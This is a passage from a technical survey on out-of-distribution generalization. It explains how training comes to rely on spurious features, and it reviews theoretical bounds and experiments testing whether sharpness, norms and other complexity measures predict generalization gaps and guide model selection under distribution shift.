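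### How training comes to rely on unreliable features

The examples so far show that a fragile model can match or beat a robust one on every source measurement, but they don't show that training will produce the fragile one. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) explain why it often does, even in tasks that look easy. Their running example is a classifier that must tell cows from camels. The animal's shape always determines the answer. The background is a *spurious* feature because it usually matches the animal in the training images, where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, but may not elsewhere.

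In the simplest version, the shape feature $x_1$ equals $y$, and the background feature $x_2$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Gradient descent on a linear model with a standard classification loss eventually approaches the *max-margin classifier*, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The margin condition is $w_1+w_2\ge1$ for animals on their usual background and $w_1-w_2\ge1$ for the others. The smallest solution is $(1,0)$, so the background gets no weight even if 99% of cows stand on grass.

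Real datasets differ because they have what Nagarajan and colleagues call a *geometric skew*. On handwritten digits and small photographs, they found that the weights needed for a margin of 1 grow with the number of training examples. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more rare and difficult cases. Photographs of animals on their usual background far outnumber the others, so the hardest photographs in that group will tend to be harder than the hardest in the smaller group.

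Suppose the hardest animals on their usual background have $x_1=0.5y$ and the hardest animals on the other background have $x_1=2y$. The conditions become $0.5w_1+w_2\ge1$ and $2w_1-w_2\ge1$. Using shape alone requires the weights $(2,0)$, with norm 2. The max-margin classifier has weights $(0.8,\,0.6)$, with norm 1. It gives a cow on sand with $x_1=0.5$ a score of $0.8\times0.5-0.6=-0.2$ and so classifies it as a camel.

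This classifier achieves the same margin with half the norm, which is why training finds it and why norm and normalized-margin measures score it better. In this case, a better score goes with *more* reliance on the background.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background weight is at least $1-2\sqrt r$, where $r$ is the norm needed to separate only the animals on unusual backgrounds, divided by the norm needed to separate all the animals. If $r$ is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, and a change of background shifts the score by at least 1.6, enough to make a margin of 1 negative. They use similar geometric reasoning to explain failures of deep networks. In one test, they drew a line in one colour channel of every training image, whatever its class, and made the line brighter in the test images, as a faulty camera might. The network's accuracy fell by about 27%.

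A *statistical skew* can make a trained classifier rely on the background even when the max-margin classifier gives it no weight. In the simplest version of the task, all examples have the same loss at the start, so the first update is proportional to the average of $yx$, which is $(1,\,2p-1)$. With $p=0.9$, the background weight initially grows 80% as fast as the shape weight. Later updates could correct this, but they shrink as the margins grow.

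With the loss $e^{-y(w\cdot x)}$ and continuous training from zero weights, we can solve for the weights exactly. The background weight rises and levels off at $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 1.10 for $p=0.9$, while the shape weight grows only logarithmically with training time. The ratio of background weight to shape weight is 0.17 after 1,000 units of time and 0.08 after a million. Nagarajan and colleagues prove the same logarithmic decay for a broader class of linear tasks. In this small example the damage is limited, because after 1,000 units the background feature would have to become almost six times as strong to change an answer. A smaller increase would be enough in harder examples, where the shape features are weaker.

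To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues included every training image twice, once with each value of a spurious feature. They then duplicated the images in which the feature agreed with the label until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates added no new points, so the geometry of the data stayed the same, but the networks became more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature.

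Their theorems cover linear models, and they expect other causes of failure in realistic tasks. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a proof for a nonlinear case. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, which no linear rule can express. But the training data also contain a linear feature that correlates with the label. When that correlation is as strong as possible, the linear feature comes to dominate a two-layer ReLU network.

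### Bounds for restricted shifts

These examples allow the target to differ from the source in any way. A complexity measure can bound OOD error if we restrict the permitted shifts. Moving an input by a distance $r$ changes a linear model's score by at most $r\lVert w\rVert$, so an answer with margin $\gamma$ cannot change unless $r$ is at least the normalized margin, $\gamma/\lVert w\rVert$. If each target input is a slightly altered source input with the same label, the normalized margin limits how much the error can increase.

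In the example of cows and camels, the classifier with weights $(0.8,\,0.6)$ stays correct when a training input moves any distance up to 1, while the shape-only classifier tolerates only 0.5. The first classifier is therefore safer against small changes of every kind. A change of background moves an input by 2, and the shape-only classifier is safer against this change because it ignores background. Choosing between them requires knowing the deployment conditions, which are not in the weights or the training data.

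Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, derive a bound of this kind for neural networks. They divide all possible labelled examples into $K$ cells. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest difference in loss between a training example and any other example in its cell. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between source and target in the share of examples that fall into each cell, added up over the cells. For a loss between 0 and 1 and $n$ examples from each distribution, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

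$$R_{P_T}(f) \le \hat R(f) + \Delta + 2\epsilon + 3\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

If the shift only moves examples within their cells, $\Delta$ is zero up to sampling error. Under further assumptions, Zou and colleagues prove an upper bound on $\epsilon$ that rises with sharpness, which they define as the squared norm of the weights times the total curvature of the training loss. A flatter minimum therefore gives a smaller upper bound on the target error, other things being equal.

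For larger shifts the bound is very loose. In the first section's shift from 99:1 to 60:40, if no cell mixes dry days with rainy nights, $\Delta$ is at least 0.78. The bound on model A's error is then at least 78%, while its true target error is 4.6%. In the road-sign example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have opposite signs in half of the target inputs and none of the source inputs. If no cell mixes different combinations of signs, $\Delta$ is at least 1, and the bound is at least 100% for both the perfect model and the one that guesses. The last term is also large. With $K=1{,}000$, as in one of the paper's experiments, bringing it down to 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 5 million examples from each distribution.

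Developers can compute the sharpness of a trained network, but they cannot check most of the other quantities and conditions before deployment. The cells contain inputs together with their labels, so estimating $\Delta$ requires labelled target data, as does estimating $\lambda$. The link between $\epsilon$ and sharpness applies to networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, where training adjusts only the output weights. Within each cell, the curvature of the loss must change smoothly from input to input, and the training example with the highest loss must lie close to a point where the loss is lowest. Both conditions involve inputs that may never have occurred in training.

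Even when these assumptions hold, the link is guaranteed only with some probability over the random hidden weights. The formula gives a probability of about 20% for high-dimensional inputs whose squared length equals their number of dimensions. Zou and colleagues extend the link to two simpler models and acknowledge that there is still no theorem for general networks with fewer assumptions. Experiments are needed to determine whether flatter networks tend to do better after the shifts that occur in practice.

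*Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) avoids cells by assuming that the loss changes at a limited rate as inputs, labels or weights change. Its bound uses the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. The bound adds sharpness to the term for this distance, so a flatter minimum does not reduce the effect of the shift itself. Schapiro and Zhao also extend the bound to models that adapt to a gradual shift in stages, and report that the result is asymptotically no better than an earlier bound without sharpness.

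## Experiments: complexity measures on unshifted test data

Theory does not settle whether complexity measures can rank real networks by their generalization gap, even on test data from the training distribution. Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and compared each measure with the gap. Many measures did not predict the gap well, although predicting it is easier than predicting performance after a shift.

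### Ten thousand networks

Jiang and colleagues varied seven *hyperparameters*, settings that developers choose before training: the network's depth and width, the learning rate, the number of images per update (batch size), the optimization algorithm, the penalty on large weights (weight decay), and the share of units switched off at random during training (dropout). Each had three possible values, giving $3^7=2{,}187$ combinations. They trained every combination five times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and once on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

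Training stopped when each network's training loss reached about 0.01. If every network had instead been trained for the same number of updates, those that learned fastest would have fitted their data most closely, and training loss alone would have predicted much of the gap between training and test error. Nearly all the networks classified over 99% of their training images correctly, so the gap was almost the same as the test error.

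The Kendall rank correlation over all pairs of networks can flatter a measure that merely detects one hyperparameter. Take four networks:

| Network | Gap (points) | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, low learning rate | 20 | 7 |
| Shallow, high learning rate | 18 | 8 |
| Deep, low learning rate | 12 | 3 |
| Deep, high learning rate | 10 | 4 |

The measure orders four of the six pairs correctly, so the correlation is $(4-2)/6=0.33$. In all four, the networks differ in depth. When two networks have the same depth, the measure always ranks the worse one as better.

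Jiang and colleagues therefore introduced a *granulated* Kendall score. For each hyperparameter $i$, they compare only networks that are identical in every other setting, and average the resulting correlations to get $\psi_i$. The score is the mean over the $n$ hyperparameters:

$$\Psi=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi_i.$$

In the example, $\psi$ is 1 for depth and −1 for learning rate, so $\Psi=0$. In the real data, a measure that depended on depth and was otherwise random would have an overall correlation of 0.36 but a granulated score of only 0.11.

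These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Measure | Overall correlation | Granulated score |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms, relative to margin | −0.57 | −0.46 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes, with $w_0=0$ | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Worst-case sharpness, combined with norm | 0.40 | 0.40 |
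| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The path norm multiplies the weights along each route from input to output and adds the squares of these products. Magnitude-aware sharpness lets each weight move in proportion to its size and measures how small the movement must be to keep the training error within 10%.

The measures based on spectral norms ranked the networks mostly backwards. Deeper networks had larger products of norms but smaller generalization gaps. Dropout also reduced the gap but tended to increase the norms. Sharpness did much better. The SVHN results were similar, with a granulated score of 0.52 for the magnitude-aware version of sharpness, though its correlation for dropout was only 0.15.

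A granulated score of 0.52 means that the measure orders about 76% of these matched pairs correctly. Going by the last row of the table, a test on about 320 held-out images would rank the matched networks about as well as the best measure in the table, since such a test has a standard error of 2 points for a network with a 15% error rate. On the overall correlation, the measure does only slightly better than the true gap with 5 points of noise (0.44), which is about the noise of a test on 50 images. Developers with a normal test set would therefore gain little from using sharpness to choose between models for unshifted data.

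### Averages and worst cases

A high average can hide a consistent failure. A measure that is always right about six hyperparameters and always wrong about the seventh has a granulated score of $5/7$, or 0.71, which is higher than any measure achieved. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory of generalization should be judged by its weakest part, so researchers should look for the changes that make it fail.

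They define an *environment* as a pair of hyperparameter settings that differ in one respect, such as a depth of 3 against a depth of 4 with everything else equal. Let $G$ and $C$ be the gap and the measure for a network with the first setting, and $G'$ and $C'$ the same for the second. The *sign-error* is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[1-\operatorname{sgn}(G'-G)\,\operatorname{sgn}(C'-C)\right],$$

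where the average is over the random seeds used in training. Without ties, this is the probability that the measure puts the two networks in the wrong order. The *robust* sign-error is the largest value in any environment. In the four-network example, the sign-error is zero for a change of depth and 100% for a change of learning rate, so the average is 50% and the robust sign-error 100%.

Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training-set size, ten times each. They discarded comparisons in which the difference was too small to establish with the 10,000 test images, which in practice meant below about 2 percentage points. Each of the 24 measures they evaluated had at least one environment in which it was wrong for every pair of networks.

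The failures depended on what changed. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but some products of norms grew with the training set in small, shallow networks, even though the generalization gap shrank. The effect of depth was much harder to predict. One of the better measures, a magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes measure, did well when depth went from 3 to 4 and failed completely when it went from 4 to 5. Almost all its failures on depth were on CIFAR-10. Changing the width usually changed the gap too little to test the measures, and only 328 of 4,000 width environments passed the noise filter.

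The robust sign-error is harsh because a single bad environment among hundreds gives a measure the worst possible score. Dziugaite and colleagues also report the 90th percentile, and on SVHN alone some measures were reliable in about 90% of environments. The average is more relevant to someone ranking a large, varied collection of networks that resembles the one in the experiment. Someone who wants to know whether a particular change will help needs to know how the measure behaves for that change.

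Average results also vary between experiments. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues found measures that predicted the effect of depth well, while Dziugaite and colleagues, whose networks had different depths and no dropout, found none that did much better than a coin flip on average. In a separate test, Dziugaite and colleagues rescaled each measure to predict the size of the generalization gap. Many measures had a smaller worst-case error than a constant guess, so they contain some information that carries over between settings.

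### A limit on universal bounds

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no bound computed only from the training set and the trained model can be *uniformly tight* in the overparameterized setting, where models have far more capacity than they need to fit their training data. A uniformly tight bound is close to the true error for every data distribution and every training algorithm.

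Suppose a coin flip determines the correct label of each of a million equally likely inputs, and the training set contains 1,000 of these inputs with their labels. One algorithm has all the correct labels built in and returns them, so its error is zero. A second algorithm copies the 1,000 training labels and flips coins for the rest, so its error is about 50%. Both lists of labels look random and fit the training set perfectly, and nothing in the list or the training set shows which algorithm was used. Any formula that predicts error from only the list and the training set must therefore, for one of the algorithms, be off by about 25 percentage points or more at least half the time.

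A bound may also take the training algorithm into account. Gastpar and colleagues prove that even then, if an algorithm learns well on certain distributions, no bound can be tight for it on all distributions.

These results rule out a universal formula for a network's error, but a measure could still work for common training methods on photographs. Anyone who proposes such a measure has to say which data and algorithms it is for. The results also concern the numerical value of a bound, while the experiments above test rankings.

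### Rényi sharpness

More recent work has tried to improve the measures. Many definitions of sharpness use the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ are the curvatures of the loss in $k$ perpendicular directions. Common measures take their sum or the largest one. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that what matters is how unevenly the curvature is spread. They divide each eigenvalue by the total to get shares $p_i$, and define the sharpness of a layer as

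$$-H_\alpha=-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i^{\alpha},$$

where $H_\alpha$ is the Rényi entropy and the order $\alpha$ controls how much weight the largest shares receive.

With $\alpha=2$, four curvatures of 1 give a sharpness of −1.39, while curvatures of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give −0.06, which counts as much sharper. Four curvatures of 100 also give −1.39, because the measure depends only on each curvature's share of the total. The measure therefore avoids the scaling problem of ordinary sharpness, since rescaling a layer changes all its curvatures by the same factor.

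Zhang, Sun and Liu tested Rényi sharpness on convolutional networks and a small vision transformer, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). They varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and optimizer. Rényi sharpness had a stronger Kendall correlation with the gap than the older measures they tried, including PAC-Bayes measures and several kinds of sharpness.

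The comparison has three weaknesses. First, they tried many values of $\alpha$ and reported the one with the highest correlation on the same networks. This biases the comparison in the measure's favor, although they also tuned some of the competing measures and found that 0.5 and 1.5 worked fairly consistently across tasks. A fairer test would fix $\alpha$ in advance. Second, they trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so differences in training loss may account for some of the correlation, though they adjusted the learning rate to the batch size to limit this. Third, they compared networks only within one architecture, which avoids the changes in depth and width that earlier measures handled worst.

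### Sharpness and complexity as a pair

PAC-Bayes measures combine sharpness with a norm in a fixed formula, and Jiang and colleagues found that leaving out the norm made little difference. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suggest that the formula may be the reason. They keep the two numbers separate and predict that one network has a smaller gap than another only when it is lower on both. The *contradiction rate* is the share of these predictions that are wrong.

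The experiments tested 16 pairs of measures in 12 settings. Each setting had one dataset, one architecture, one optimization algorithm and between 24 and 58 well-trained networks. One successful pair combines the *function norm*, which is the overall size of a network's output scores on a fixed set of images, with the average rise in loss under large random changes to the weights, where the standard deviation of each change is half the weight's size. This pair's contradiction rate was below 10% in 10 of the 12 settings. Across 223 networks pooled from six settings, the rate was 2.7%, compared with 30.7% when the ordinary weight norm replaced the function norm.

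The contradiction rate depended heavily on the size of the random changes. One test used ResNet18, a common convolutional network, trained without batch normalization (a step that standardizes the outputs of each layer). Pairing the weight norm with sharpness gave a contradiction rate of 49.5% when sharpness was measured with infinitesimal changes and 3.4% when it was measured with large ones. No pair worked well for WideResNet, a wider network, without batch normalization, where the lowest rate was 27.7%.

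Contradiction rates look better than ordinary error rates partly because the method makes no prediction when the two measures disagree. In the ResNet18 setting without batch normalization, large-change sharpness alone misorders 19.1% of all pairs of networks and the function norm alone misorders 16.2%, while their contradiction rate together is 1.5%. When the measures disagree, exactly one is wrong, so these figures imply that they agree on about 67% of pairs and that the method leaves the rest unordered. Even if the two measures made their mistakes independently, the contradiction rate would be only 4.4%, so most of the improvement comes from setting aside the pairs on which they disagree.

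Cheng and colleagues also define the gap as test loss minus training loss, and loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Doubling all of a network's output scores leaves its answers unchanged, but it doubles the function norm and roughly doubles the loss on confidently wrong answers. The function norm may therefore predict which network is more overconfident without predicting which makes more mistakes. Zhang, Sun and Liu also use a loss gap, so a high correlation in either study does not guarantee that the measure ranks networks equally well by accuracy.

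### Association and cause

All four experimental studies test for associations across training runs that the researchers varied on purpose. A smaller batch size, for example, might reduce both sharpness and the gap without one causing the other. The granulated score has the same problem, because the hyperparameter that changes can still affect both. Jiang and colleagues tried to go further by calculating how much a measure reduces uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger gap, once the values of up to two hyperparameters are known. Magnitude-aware sharpness reduced the remaining uncertainty by as little as 5%.

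Training a network to have low sharpness is a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues did this with an approximation to Rényi sharpness, and one network's CIFAR-100 accuracy rose from 72.6% to 75.7%. An established method that penalizes ordinary sharpness reached 74.9%. But Cheng and colleagues point out that a penalty can be useful in training without being a good predictor of test performance. Weight decay often improves test performance, yet the sum of squared weights, which it penalizes, has the same scaling problem as ordinary sharpness.

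Most of the networks in these studies are small by current standards, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs do not reflect models in production. Zhang, Sun and Liu also include 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs) and 72 versions of CLIP (a model pretrained on captioned images). All the networks are image classifiers, so the results may not carry over to the detectors and planners in a driving system.

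## Experiments: complexity measures on shifted test data

Developers already know a model's held-out accuracy, so a complexity measure is worth computing only if it ranks models on shifted data better than held-out accuracy does, or if it separates models whose held-out accuracy is similar. Studies since 2021 have found few measures that do either reliably, and their results on sharpness conflict.

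### The terms of the domain adaptation bound

In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) trained about 12,000 image classifiers on three datasets, each with several domains. The first dataset has handwritten digits rotated by a different angle in each domain, the second has photographs from different collections, and the third has pictures in different styles, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained each classifier on some of the domains and tested it on another. For every choice of training domains, they tried 100 random combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings.

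They first tested the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, which limits the target error to the sum of the source error, the divergence between source and target, and $\lambda$, the lowest total error that a single model can achieve on both. They calculated the divergence and $\lambda$ from the networks' internal features. $\lambda$ was usually small, so one classifier could have handled both source and target, but the divergence was large, which made the bound loose.

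A loose bound can still rank networks correctly, so Vedantam and colleagues tested the rankings with the Spearman correlation, which, like Kendall's, runs from −1 to 1. Source error alone had a correlation of 0.71 with target error. The best versions of the full bound reached about 0.5. Without $\lambda$, which requires target labels, they fell to about 0.15, so adding the divergence to the source error made the ranking far worse.

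The divergence can mislead because a network's features may separate source from target without confusing the classes. Suppose the features record a scene's brightness and, separately, whether it contains a pedestrian. A classifier that uses brightness can separate day from night perfectly, so the divergence is large. But the rule for detecting pedestrians ignores brightness and works equally well at night.

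Other measures did better than the divergence, but few improved on source error:

| Measure | Correlation alone | Combined with source error |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.71 | – |
| Entropy of predictions on target inputs | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Entropy of predictions on source inputs | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Path norm | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Sharpness | 0.12 | 0.71 |

Entropy is high when a network spreads its probability over many classes, so it measures lack of confidence. The Jacobian norm measures how much the outputs change when the input changes slightly. The last column uses the same weighting of the two numbers for all datasets and domains.

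Combining sharpness with source error predicted target error no better than source error alone. When the researchers fitted a separate weighting for each domain, which requires knowing the target error of other networks in that domain, sharpness still added almost nothing (0.713 against 0.712). The path norm was no more helpful.

Entropy on target inputs predicted target error slightly better overall than source error did, because of the rotated digits, where its correlation was 0.85 against 0.74. On each of the other two datasets, its correlation was about 0.07 lower than that of source error. The Jacobian norm was even less consistent, with a correlation of 0.83 on the digits and about zero on the others. The correlations for both measures may be slightly inflated, because Vedantam and colleagues tried several versions of most measures and reported the one that correlated best with target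 error. They were looking for ideas for a better theory and did not propose any of the measures for practical use.

### Stability around target inputs

In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) obtained much higher correlations by testing how stable a classifier's answers are around each target input. They make ten altered copies of the input, for example by distorting an image or replacing some words in a sentence, and find the share of copies that receive the most common answer. If a classifier labels eight copies of a product review as positive and two as negative, that share is 0.8. The classifier's *local manifold smoothness* is the average share over all target inputs, which can be calculated without labels.

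The experiments covered 3,222 models and more than 100 pairs of training and test domains. The tasks were classifying images, predicting the star ratings of reviews, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For images, the average Kendall correlation between smoothness and accuracy on the test domain was 0.75, compared with 0.54 for an established method that estimates accuracy from a model's confidence.

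The correlation depended on how they altered the inputs, and was only 0.20 when they just flipped and cropped the images. It also depended on how far the test data had shifted from the training data. On sentence pairs from medical notes, which contain many terms absent from the training data, no version exceeded 0.25 for convolutional networks, while the best reached 0.54 for RoBERTa, a pretrained language model.

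Smoothness alone does not measure accuracy, because a classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly smooth. The method therefore works only among models that have learned something. In some of the text experiments, Ng and colleagues replaced a share of the training labels with random ones to get a wide enough range of accuracies. This probably makes the models easier to rank, since bad labels can make a model both less accurate and less stable.

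The method also needs target inputs, which developers may not have before deployment. Ng and colleagues tried two measures that need only the weights, the spectral norm and the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). Both measures had correlations with target accuracy that were close to zero or negative.

### Sharper networks with lower error

Most early experiments on sharpness used small convolutional networks. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, turned to larger models, most of them transformers. Their main measure is *adaptive sharpness*, the largest rise in training loss when each weight may change by a small fraction $\rho$ of its own size:

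$$\max_{|\beta_j|\,\le\,\rho|w_j|}\hat R(w+\beta)-\hat R(w).$$

For image models, $\rho$ was 0.002, so a weight of 5 could move by at most 0.01. This measure avoids the scaling problem of ordinary sharpness. The researchers also compared only networks with the same architecture, which is an easier test than comparing networks of different depths and widths.

The first experiment used 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The shifted data consisted of sketches, artistic renditions of objects, and photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers. The correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative on both ordinary and shifted images. A negative correlation means that sharper networks tended to make fewer errors.

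The second experiment used the pretrained model CLIP and 71 versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not predict which versions had the lowest error on ordinary ImageNet images, but on all three kinds of shifted images, sharper models consistently had lower error.

The third experiment came closest to testing whether sharpness provides information that held-out accuracy doesn't. It used 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same sentence pairs with different random seeds. Their accuracy on held-out pairs was almost identical. The shifted test, HANS, contains sentence pairs designed so that shortcuts such as counting shared words give the wrong answer. Across the full collection of 100 such models, accuracy on one part of HANS ranged from 5% to 55%. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04,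 so sharpness was of little use for predicting these differences.

*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) looked for a more useful signal in single layers. Fine-tuning CLIP often improves its accuracy on the new task but makes it less robust to other shifts. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models can recover some of the robustness, though in some cases no average beats the original. On nine fine-tuned models, the sharpness of the whole network again did not predict accuracy on hard photographs, and flatter models did worse.

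The sharpness of certain layers was more informative. In models that gained from averaging, accuracy began to fall at the mixture where at least one layer became almost perfectly flat. Models that did not gain had such a layer from the start. But Abdollahpoorrostam shows the layers of only four models and computes sharpness from labelled target images. Anyone with those labels can measure target accuracy directly, so the result may help explain failures but does not predict them before deployment.

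### Forty measures on corrupted images

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of measures that need no target data, in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on two altered versions of its test set. CIFAR-10-C contains images corrupted by, for example, noise or blur, while CIFAR-10-P contains short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. Their main correlation analysis for CIFAR-10-P used only random noise of one severity.

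The researchers trained networks with three architectures: a three-layer convolutional network, a 32-layer ResNet, and Network in Network, a convolutional design from 2013. They varied the optimizer, learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay, and for Network in Network they also varied depth and width. This produced 12,975 finished training runs.

They computed 40 measures for each network. These included the sizes, norms, margins and sharpness measures from earlier studies, as well as *calibration errors*, which compare a network's confidence with its accuracy. If a network is 90% confident on a group of images but classifies only 80% of them correctly, its calibration error on that group is 10 percentage points. Another measure, the *input-gradient norm*, is similar to the Jacobian norm and measures how quickly the loss changes as the image changes.

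The first stage of the analysis uses the granulated Kendall score of Jiang and colleagues, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting. The first three columns below show the score for the OOD gap or, for clean images, the ordinary generalization gap. The last column shows the score for the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted test images. All scores are averaged over the three architectures.

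| Measure | Clean gap | CIFAR-10-C gap | CIFAR-10-P gap | Drop from clean to CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Sharpness times distance from initial weights | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Largest calibration error | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
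| Norm of all weights | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.02 |

These are weak signals. Without ties, a score of 0.21 means that a measure orders about 60% of matched pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Magnitude-aware sharpness scored 0.52 in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues but only 0.17 here even on clean images, so the shift doesn't explain the difference. The two studies calculate the measure differently. Nakai and colleagues also trained every network for 100 passes through the data, whereas Jiang and colleagues stopped each one at the same training loss.

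The input-gradient norm did not help predict the clean gap but had some value for predicting the shifted gaps. Developers who tested it only on clean images would have discarded it. For some measures, the correlation with the gap changed sign under shift. Among networks that differed only in weight decay, the norm of all weights had a correlation of 0.29 with the clean gap and −0.18 with the gap on CIFAR-10-C, so networks with smaller weights tended to have a smaller gap on clean images but a larger one on corrupted images. The corresponding correlations for sharpness were −0.13 and 0.23.

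The last column matters most to developers who already have a clean test score, because they don't yet know the drop. In that column, the sharpness measures scored less than half as high as they did for the CIFAR-10-C gap, and the magnitude-aware version scored close to a third as high. The input-gradient norm's score fell less, but a score of 0.15 still means that it ordered only about 58% of matched pairs correctly.

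Averaging over architectures also hides large differences between them. For the CIFAR-10-C gap, the calibration measures' scores averaged 0.36 for the Network in Network architecture, 0.09 for the ResNet and 0.04 for the simple network.

In the second stage, Nakai and colleagues calculated the sign-error metric from Dziugaite and colleagues for each change of settings. For Network in Network on CIFAR-10-C, many measures performed at or below chance when the learning rate changed but were much more reliable when weight decay changed. A developer tuning the learning rate would therefore get little help from a measure that does well on average.

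### Choosing one network

The third stage is the closest to what developers do. They train many networks and have to pick one. Nakai and colleagues divided the runs into 26 sets, 13 for each of the two shifts, and used each measure to choose one network per set. Let $g$ be a network's OOD gap. The *normalized regret* of a choice is

$$\frac{g(\text{chosen})-g(\text{best})}{g(\text{worst})-g(\text{best})}.$$

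The regret is 0 if the measure picks the network with the smallest gap in the set and 1 if it picks the one with the largest. If the gaps run from 20 to 40 points and the measure picks a network with a gap of 24, the regret is $(24-20)/(40-20)=0.2$.

The main analysis includes only the 9,682 runs with an average training loss of at most 0.01. The last column in the table gives the results without this filter.

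| Network chosen | Mean regret | 95% interval | Choice in best fifth | Mean regret, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest sharpness times distance from initial weights | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 | 58% | 0.071 |
| Lowest input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 | 65% | 0.144 |
| Lowest sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 | 62% | 0.243 |
| Highest clean validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 | 58% | 0.300 |
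| Lowest expected calibration error | 0.206 | 0.138–0.283 | 42% | 0.286 |
| Random | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 | 20% | 0.478 |
| Lowest clean validation loss | 0.435 | 0.302–0.573 | 23% | 0.370 |

The best measures clearly beat random choice, but their advantage over validation accuracy is small and uncertain. In a set with gaps from 20 to 40 points, the difference between 0.132 and 0.178 amounts to 0.9 points, and the intervals overlap heavily. The overlap does not rule out a real difference, because both rules were applied to the same sets, but Nakai and colleagues do not report a paired comparison of the two. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because they are calculated as if the 26 sets were independent, although many share training runs. Part of the top measure's lead may also be luck, because it is the best of 40.

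Validation loss, which also depends on confidence, did much worse than validation accuracy, although both are computed from the same images. Several measures from the theoretical literature did worse than random choice. The product of spectral norms had a regret of 0.624. Choosing the network whose weights had moved the least from their initial values gave a regret of 0.753, the worst result. The top measure multiplies sharpness by the distance the weights moved, so sharpness must account for its success.

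Nakai and colleagues warn that, because the target is the OOD gap, their results do not show which measure would select the most accurate network. With the filter, however, the network with the smallest gap is nearly as accurate as the best one. A misclassified image gets a probability of at most one half for its correct class, so its loss is at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$. If the average training loss is at most 0.01, at most $0.01/0.69\approx1.4\%$ of the training images are misclassified. The gap then differs from the error rate on shifted images by at most 1.4 percentage points.

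Without the filter, the sets can include networks that have barely learned anything, which may have small gaps and be very flat. This may explain why the top measure's lead over validation accuracy grows from 0.046 to 0.229. Picking the network with the highest training accuracy avoids such networks but gives a regret of 0.469, about the same as random choice.

One problem with the filter is that the researchers did not set its threshold in advance. Thresholds of 0.005 and 0.02 gave similar results in the comparisons they repeated, so the exact value seems to matter less than whether a filter is used at all.

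The severity of the corruption may matter more. Nakai and colleagues repeated the selection test separately for the five severities of CIFAR-10-C:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, lowest sharpness | 0.138 | 0.049 | 0.138 | 0.102 | 0.103 |
| Regret, highest validation accuracy | 0.129 | 0.171 | 0.346 | 0.331 | 0.365 |
| Regret, random choice | 0.335 | 0.396 | 0.414 | 0.526 | 0.508 |
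| Number of sets | 5 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

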